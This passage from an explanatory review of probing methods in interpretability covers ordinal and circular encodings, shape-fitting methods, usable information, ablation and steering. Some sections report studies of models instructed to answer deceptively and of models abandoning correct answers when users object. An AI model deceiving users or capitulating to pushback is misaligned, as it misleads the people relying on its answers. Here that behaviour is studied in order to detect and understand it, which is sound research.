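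They compared the results with three alternatives: the same regression on an untrained encoder, a small non-linear network on the original vectors, and an encoder retrained for the attribute. These are some of the average correlations over the seven encoders:

| Attribute (dataset) | Untrained | Linear | Non-linear | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group (Adience) | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
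| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF) | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Decade of photograph (HCI) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Head tilt up or down (Kinect) | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Head turn left or right (Kinect) | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.97 |

For most attributes, a single direction recovers nearly as much of the order as the non-linear network does. Head turn is an exception, and its average score combines very different results from different encoders. DINOv2, trained on images alone, scored 0.80 on head turn, while a version of CLIP, trained on images with captions, scored 0.12. The untrained encoders score well above 0 on some attributes, so simple image statistics explain part of the order.

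None of these comparisons rules out unordered clusters, but another experiment largely does. Sonthalia and colleagues drew a direction from a single picture at the bottom of the scale to one at the top. On Adience, which has eight age groups, this direction achieved an average correlation of about 0.75. The six groups in between did not affect the choice of direction. If it had separated the youngest and oldest groups perfectly and put everyone else in random order, the correlation would have been only about 0.48, given the sizes of the groups. The middle groups must therefore have been largely in order too.

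The directions also transferred between datasets, though imperfectly. The age direction from Adience scored 0.68 on UTKFace, another face dataset, where a direction trained on UTKFace itself scored 0.81. The UTKFace direction scored 0.55 on Adience, compared with 0.91 for Adience's own. The two age directions had a cosine of 0.36, which is low, but noisy estimates of the same direction can differ that much. For crowd size, a direction learned from 1,201 pictures did better on a second dataset than one learned from that dataset's own 300 pictures (0.82 against 0.75).

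Some of the transfer was accidental. A direction trained to rank pictures by beauty also ranked one of the crowd datasets by crowd size, with a correlation of 0.49. A high rank correlation, like high probe accuracy, can come from an attribute that correlates with the one being tested.

### Ordered labels in multimodal language models

In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that also take images encode ordered classes in order. They trained linear probes on the models' internal vectors to predict age group, the grade of an eye disease, the decade of a photograph and the aesthetic quality of a picture. The highest Spearman correlation was 0.938, for age group in Qwen3-VL.

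The researchers reported results from the layer with the best test score, which inflates them. For the decades, the inflation is probably small, because a correlation of 0.84 on 265 test photographs would vary by about 0.02 between samples.

The prompt had a much larger effect. With a neutral prompt, the correlation for disease grade at the last token was between 0.26 and 0.37 in the three models tested. With a prompt that described the grading scale and requested a grade, it was about 0.76 in all three. So a low score under the neutral prompt didn't mean the models couldn't extract the grade from the image.

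For Qwen3-VL, Li and colleagues also reported the accuracy and mean absolute error of a probe, along with the accuracy of the model's written answers to a simple prompt:

| Label | Levels | Probe accuracy | Probe mean absolute error | Written accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 8 | 79% | 0.23 | 58% |
| Disease grade | 5 | 91% | 0.09 | 69% |
| Decade | 5 | 69% | 0.36 | 33% |
| Aesthetic quality | 5 | 62% | 0.44 | 40% |

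The disease figures need a baseline, because 73% of the eye images show no disease. Always answering "no disease" would be right more often than the model's written answers, with a mean absolute error of 0.53. The probe does much better than that. (The more detailed prompt raised the written accuracy to 84%, so much of the gap there came from the prompt.)

The probe used separate weights for every level, so its accuracy can't show that the levels lie along one direction. The sizes of its errors are better evidence of order. For the decades, the probe was wrong on 31% of photographs, and those errors were off by 1.15 decades on average. If they had been spread evenly over the other four decades, the average would have been 2. Photographs from neighbouring decades were the hardest to tell apart. An ordered encoding would be expected to produce this pattern, but it could also arise because neighbouring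 decades look more alike.

### Curved encodings

A linear probe can read a level from a straight encoding, but little else about it. If the encoding is curved, the probe can also read other functions of the level, such as how close it is to the middle of the scale, which the vertical position shows on the semicircle. A researcher can therefore look for a bend by training a linear probe to predict (level − 3)² as well as the level. Unordered clusters also pass this test, so it needs a control in which the order of the levels is scrambled.

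Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a general version called the Manifold Probe. An ordinary regression fixes the target in advance, such as the year z in which a song came out. The Manifold Probe chooses the target too, by finding the smooth function f that a linear probe can predict best:

loss = Σ (f(z) − w · x − b)² + penalties

The penalties discourage large weights and wiggly functions. Modell also requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect but useless answer. The method then looks for more functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Together, the functions describe the shape of the curve.

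Modell applied the method to Llama 2-7b using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, holding out half for testing. Several functions of the release year were linearly readable at layer 16, and combinations of them roughly separated the decades. Shifting the model's vectors along the curve also moved the years the model wrote towards a chosen target.

Another approach is to follow the curve with local probes, each sensitive to one part of the scale. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, did this with a small Llama 3.2 model that read long lists of random numbers. Each list came from a normal distribution with a mean between 300 and 700, in steps of 50. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number roughly matched the true distribution, so it had estimated the mean.

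A classifier with one direction for each of the nine means correctly classified 87% of held-out vectors at the first layer and 99% at the last, compared with 11% for guessing. The directions for neighbouring means were similar and turned gradually along the scale. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs, but its accuracy fell for pairs further from its training values. This matches the semicircle, where a direction that separates two neighbouring levels fails to separate levels elsewhere, although every level is easy to read.

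The bend also affected attempts to change the model's estimate. When Sarfati and colleagues moved vectors in a straight line from the centre for 300 towards the centre for 700, the predicted numbers became too spread out on the way. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to the correct value.

### Days of the week

Some orders, such as the days of the week, have no beginning or end. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, so a faithful encoding of the week would be a circle, and no single direction can put the days on a circle in order. A circular probe can recover the order with two weighted sums, one trained to predict cos(2πz/7) and the other sin(2πz/7), where z is the day, numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday.

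With an ordinary regression, a researcher can easily mistake a circle for a straight line. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a perfect circle, and the researcher numbers them from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday. The best linear probe ranks them as Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Saturday. This order has a Spearman correlation of 0.79 with the calendar, which looks like good evidence for a straight line. Renumbering the days to start from Thursday and refitting the probe distinguishes the two shapes. The correlation stays at 0.79 if the days lie on a circle, but falls from 1 to 0.5 if they lie on a straight line from Monday to Sunday.

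In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months in circles. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and searched for groups of similar directions. The search didn't use the order of the days, so it couldn't have imposed the circle.

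They then asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama answered 29. To test whether the circle affected the answers, they fitted a circular probe to the top five PCA components, replaced one day's position on the circle with another's, and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

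The model may not use the circle to do the calculation, though. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that for "six months after August", Llama-3.1-8B first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the vector from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. The circle was present at the word "August", but at the end of the question it appeared reliably only several layers after the addition.

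Points can also form a circle even if the positions between them mean nothing. Engels and colleagues had found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move Monday's vector slightly towards Tuesday's, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

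Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. The calendar order itself seems to be real. In every set of weekday centres they fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven centres in the full space visited the days in calendar order. For any one set, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 360.

Their test on ordinary web text also shows how context can hide clusters. They collected 49,678 excerpts that ended in a weekday and projected the vectors from about two thirds of them onto the plane of the circle. The points for each day had a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart, so the days overlapped heavily. They then replaced the final word of every excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the excerpt's seven vectors. The spread fell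 to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The earlier words had mostly moved all seven days together, which spread out each day's points without changing the arrangement of the days.

### Comparing candidate shapes

A researcher who doesn't know whether a label forms a line, a curve, a circle or separate clusters can test these possibilities against one another with SMDS, a method introduced in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026).

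Each candidate shape is a formula for how far apart two labels should be. For dates numbered from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), with δ as the difference between two dates, the formulas include:

| Shape | Distance | 1 January to 1 December (δ = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| Line | δ | 0.92 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) | 1.98 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)) | 0.50 |
| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, otherwise 1 | 1 |

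SMDS then looks for a linear projection W, usually to three dimensions, in which the distances between the representations match the formula:

loss = Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

Here y is the label and d is the candidate distance. Finally, the method measures the mismatch on held-out data, which Tiblias and colleagues call stress:

S = Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)| − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

The shape with the lowest stress fits best.

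The researchers tested eight versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma on short passages about dates, times and durations. Dates fitted a circle best in all eight models, though in one of them the best fit was a variant of the circle with a different distance formula. Durations fitted a logarithmic line, but the durations in the dataset were also spaced logarithmically. The best shape also depended on the question. When the prompt asked who was born in a particular season, the same dates formed separate clusters.

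A control with randomised labels gave much higher stress, so SMDS doesn't produce whatever shape the user requests. For durations in Llama-3.2-3B, −log S (higher means a better fit) was 2.17 with the real labels and 0.47 with the random ones.

Choosing between shapes is less certain than detecting that some structure exists. Several shapes often had similar stress, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to identify a clear best fit for each task. They suggest that a model may hold several valid arrangements of the same label at once. A linear projection can move four well-separated groups, such as the seasons, into almost any arrangement, so their stress is weak evidence of how the model arranges them. With hundreds of different dates, the projection has much less freedom, so a good fit to a circle is stronger evidence.

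## What a successful or failed probe does and does not show

Researchers often conclude from a probe's score that a model knows something, or that it doesn't. Four claims are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is present in some form | Inputs from different classes produce different vectors |
| A linear probe can decode it | A high score on held-out data, with suitable controls |
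| The model computed it | The same probe does clearly worse on the model's input |
| The model uses it | Changing the information in the vectors changes the model's behaviour |

### Why "present" is a weak claim

Language models lose almost nothing about the text they read. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that if a decoder-only model, such as GPT-2 or LLaMA, starts with random parameters, different texts produce different vectors at the last token with probability 1. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same vector. Their program, SIPIT, reconstructs the exact text from one layer's vectors by trying tokens at each position until the calculated vector matches the saved one.

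The theorem also covers models that have had no training. If a statement's text determines whether it is true, that information is present even in a network with random parameters, so its presence is no evidence of learning. (The proof is about text. An image encoder may really discard detail when it compresses a picture.)

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument about BERT. Computing vectors from a sentence can't add information about its grammar, and if every sentence has different vectors, no information is lost either. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much grammatical information as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers estimating this amount should use the most accurate probe available, however complex, which contradicts Hewitt and Liang's case for selective probes.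 They also accepted that their result casts doubt on the purpose of probing, and that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed such a definition. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In the standard theory, it contains the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a reader with limited computing power can learn nothing from it. Their measure therefore depends on a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes:

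usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can reach for the label Y without the representation X, and H_V(Y|X) is the lowest it can reach with X. In the earlier example with two equally common classes, a probe cut the loss from 1 bit per label to 0.58. If no linear probe does better, the representation holds 0.42 bits of linearly usable information.

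Computation can increase usable information. Under standard information theory, decrypting a message adds no information, but it makes the message readable. Similarly, a network's layers can make information in the input accessible to a linear probe.

### Computed or passed on

Since a probe for parts of speech can rely on the word's identity, Pimentel and colleagues measured what BERT adds by subtracting the information in the word alone:

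gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

One study estimated how much information BERT's representations carry about a linguistic label and compared this with the information in the word's identity alone. For parts of speech, the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, it was higher in all of them, but by at most 12%. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a corresponding measure for usable information, which is the information a family of probes can extract beyond what a given variable provides.

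*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter et al., 2026) made this comparison for two Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning on hard mathematics problems. A probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's lead was smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had decided in advance to require. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, which suggests that the vectors held a little extra information. But no single probe was more accurate than a rule based only on text length at finding the step where the reasoning became unrecoverable.

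### What a linear probe can miss

Suppose a layer stores two facts about a statement. The number x₁ is 1 if the statement contains "not" and −1 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the underlying claim is false and −1 if it is true.

| Statement | x₁ | x₂ | x₁x₂ | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | 1 | −1 | No |
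| Paris is not in France | 1 | −1 | −1 | No |

This is the exclusive-or problem, in which a statement is false if exactly one of the two numbers is 1. If the four types are equally common, the best logistic regression sets both weights to zero and gives every statement a probability of 50%. Every direction has an AUROC of 0.5, because each class's scores are symmetric around 0. A line that cuts off one corner would classify three of the four types correctly, but its log loss would be higher. A quadratic probe can also use the product x₁x₂, so it classifies every statement correctly. A quadratic probe can therefore use a full bit of information about truth from this layer, while a linear probe can use none.

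The quadratic probe's success does not show that the model computed the product, though. The model may have stored only the two factors, in which case the probe multiplied them.

A network can also finish the calculation and store the result in a form that linear probes miss. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, published a puzzle about a small network that detects eight features of a text, such as whether it mentions a colour, a food or a country. The network gets each feature right more than 95% of the time. Linear probes on the 64 numbers of one hidden layer had an AUC of at least 0.995 for seven features but only 0.487 for "country". A small non-linear probe reached 0.987 for "country".

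The network had stored "country" along the direction for "food". A large positive position along that direction meant that the text mentioned food, and a large negative position meant that it didn't. A position near zero, on either side, meant that the text mentioned a country. The squared position alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. The two features were unrelated in the data, so correlation can't explain this. The puzzle was built around one such feature, so it doesn't show how common they are, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in language models, where a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

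### Making a negative result informative

A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to the shape of the encoding. The researcher may have read the wrong layer or token, had too few examples, or used inaccurate labels. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a probe that is right about 90% of inputs will agree with only 74% of the labels (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

A good way to find out what a procedure could have detected is to plant a signal of known size. The researcher takes the real vectors, assigns random labels, adds a fixed small vector to every member of one class and repeats the whole procedure, then tries other sizes. For the two Gaussian classes in 1,000 dimensions used earlier, with 100 training and 100 test examples, the results would be roughly as follows, if any accuracy above 60% counts as a detection:

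| Distance between class means | Best possible linear accuracy | Expected probe accuracy | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 53% | 8% |
| 2 | 84% | 62% | 64% |
| 3 | 93% | 74% | Almost 100% |

An accuracy of 52% in this set-up would be good evidence against a distance of 3. It would be weak evidence against a distance of 2, even though a probe trained on unlimited data could classify 84% of inputs correctly at that distance.

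*Excess Separability* (2026) planted signals to check a test for whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training. The test detected signals of strength 1.5 about 80% of the time and those of strength 3 every time, and the paper concludes that a null result needs a stated detection floor. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the procedure reliably detected a planted signal only when it was about 7.7 times as strong as the measured one, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

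An easy control does much less to show that a failed probe reflects a real absence. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a language model will abandon a correct answer when the user objects. In the five smallest of their eight models, the AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.68, below the 0.70 they had required in advance. The same procedure perfectly separated conversations with an objection from those without one in all eight models, so they concluded that the failures showed a real absence. But an objection is obvious in the text, so the control mainly shows that the code works. Noisy labels may also have lowered the scores, since the language model that graded the answers agreed with a human on only 81% of a sample of 200.

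Sometimes a control shows that a measurement can't work. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested how strongly various directions in the language model OLMo-3 overlapped with a set of directions for moral content. At the token just before the model's reply, held-out moral directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, while the top 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. So a low score at that token is not evidence that a direction is unrelated to morality.

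### Removing a direction

To remove a probe's direction v, scaled to length 1, and test whether the model uses it, a researcher replaces each vector h with

h − (h · v)v

which has no component along v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this at all 80 layers of a language model, since later layers could otherwise write the component back. The direction was linked to a behaviour the paper calls derailing. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23, so the effect depended on the direction chosen.

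Removing one feature's direction can damage other features. Suppose truth has the direction (1, 0) and politeness has (0.6, 0.8). Removing the truth direction turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), which also weakens the politeness signal. A change in behaviour could therefore come from losing the truth signal or from weakening the politeness signal.

Removing a probe's direction can also leave information behind. Let s be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and suppose a layer stores x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where n is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best probe is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and recovers s. Removing that direction leaves both numbers at s/2 + n, and a new probe would still be right 69% of the time. Removing the direction between the class averages, which lies along x₁, leaves only noise. A researcher should therefore train a new probe after the removal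 before concluding that the model didn't need the information.

Aamir and Bin Adil removed their directions from three models and measured how often the models still reversed correct answers:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Change in reversals (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

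All three directions predicted reversals better than shuffled labels did, but removing only one of them had a clear effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters to the model. Three models are weak evidence for that, and the interval for Qwen-1.5B is wide enough to include the effect found in Qwen-7B.

### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

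In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False", and trained a truth probe on its vectors. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split each vector into features from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 on each list had only 12 features in common.

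Removing 16 features from the top of both lists changed 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own output by 0.24, compared with 0.05 for the shared features. The features that most affected the probe were therefore often not the ones that most affected the model.

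The difference was smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. Removing random features changed only 1.0%, so the probe-only features did matter somewhat.

### Shifting a direction

A researcher can also steer a model by pushing its vectors along a direction instead of removing that direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a noise-cancelling probe and the difference between class averages. They kept the side effect on unrelated text the same for every direction, so that none could do better just by disturbing the model more. Steering favoured directions closer to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations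 of layer, model and concept. The example with x₁ and x₂ shows why this can happen. The probe needs x₂ to cancel the noise, but truth affects only x₁, so pushing along the probe's direction also changes a number unrelated to truth.

Steering can correct a model's errors without showing how the model normally works. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave the language model Pythia-1.4B lists that paired names with tasks and asked for one name's task. When a probe decoded a different answer from the one the model gave, they pushed the model's internal vector towards the probe's answer. In the fully trained model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push corrected 21. Earlier in training it corrected 56 of 298, but overall accuracy fell slightly because the push also made some correct answers wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha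 note that even the result in the fully trained model doesn't show that the unmodified model uses the same direction.

An intervention can succeed by acting through a normally inactive path, a hazard that Reblitz-Richardson also discusses. Suppose a model represents true statements as (1, 0) and false ones as (−1, 0). Later layers ignore the first number. The second is always 0, but changing it would affect the answer. If a researcher replaces a false statement's position along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of a true one, the vector becomes (0, 1). The answer may then change because the second number changed, although the model never uses the first number, which separates the classes. Checking that the altered vectors resemble ordinary ones helps catch this.

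### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Researchers sometimes say that a model knows an answer it fails to give. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, of which 144 needed urgent attention. The model's answers flagged 45% of the urgent cases, while a linear probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call this difference a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. Steering corrected at most 19 of the 79 missed cases.

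The gap between the probe's result and the model's answers is probably much smaller than it appears. An AUROC and a detection rate are different measures, and a better method of reading the model's answers raised the detection rate to 73%. The probe may also have relied on where the cases came from. Doctors had written 132 of the urgent cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. Classifying the cases by source alone would give an AUROC of 0.83. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.954 at every layer, which also suggests that much of the difference between urgent and harmless cases lay in their wording.

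When a probe finds the correct answer and the model gives a wrong one, the information may still have reached the model's output. In an example by Ravulapalli and Chadha, a model scores two possible answers. The first always scores 0, and the second scores −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The second score therefore identifies the correct answer every time, but the model always chooses the first answer because its rule for choosing doesn't use that information.

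### Is linear decodability the right standard?

The best argument for linear probes is that models also use linear maps to extract information from their vectors. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) point out that attention moves information between tokens with a linear map, and that another linear map turns the last layer's vector into scores for the next token. They prove that any feature decoded through such a map must lie in a fixed subspace, whatever the context. A linear probe therefore tests what the next linear step could extract.

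In one experiment, a small transformer was trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with a non-linear network in place of its linear output step. In some runs the model was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the vectors fed to that network reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. This supports the idea that a linear output step encourages linear encodings, and shows that a model with a non-linear output step can work well without them.

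The theorem is narrower than it may sound, because it assumes that a linear map can decode the feature. Ordinary transformers also contain non-linear readers, since every layer has an MLP. A typical MLP takes weighted sums and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Two such units are enough to calculate the size of a number regardless of its sign:

|z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z)

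An MLP could therefore read the puzzle's "country" feature in a single step. Linear decodability doesn't guarantee that the model uses a feature either, because a probe can rely on a direction that none of the model's own maps read.

The argument for linear probes is strongest at the last layer, where the model computes its output scores from the vector using only a linear map, usually after a simple rescaling. In earlier layers, a small MLP trained on the same data is a useful second probe. If it does much better than the linear probe on held-out data, the distinction may be available to the model's next MLP, or the probe may have computed the distinction itself from other information in the vector. An intervention is needed to tell which.
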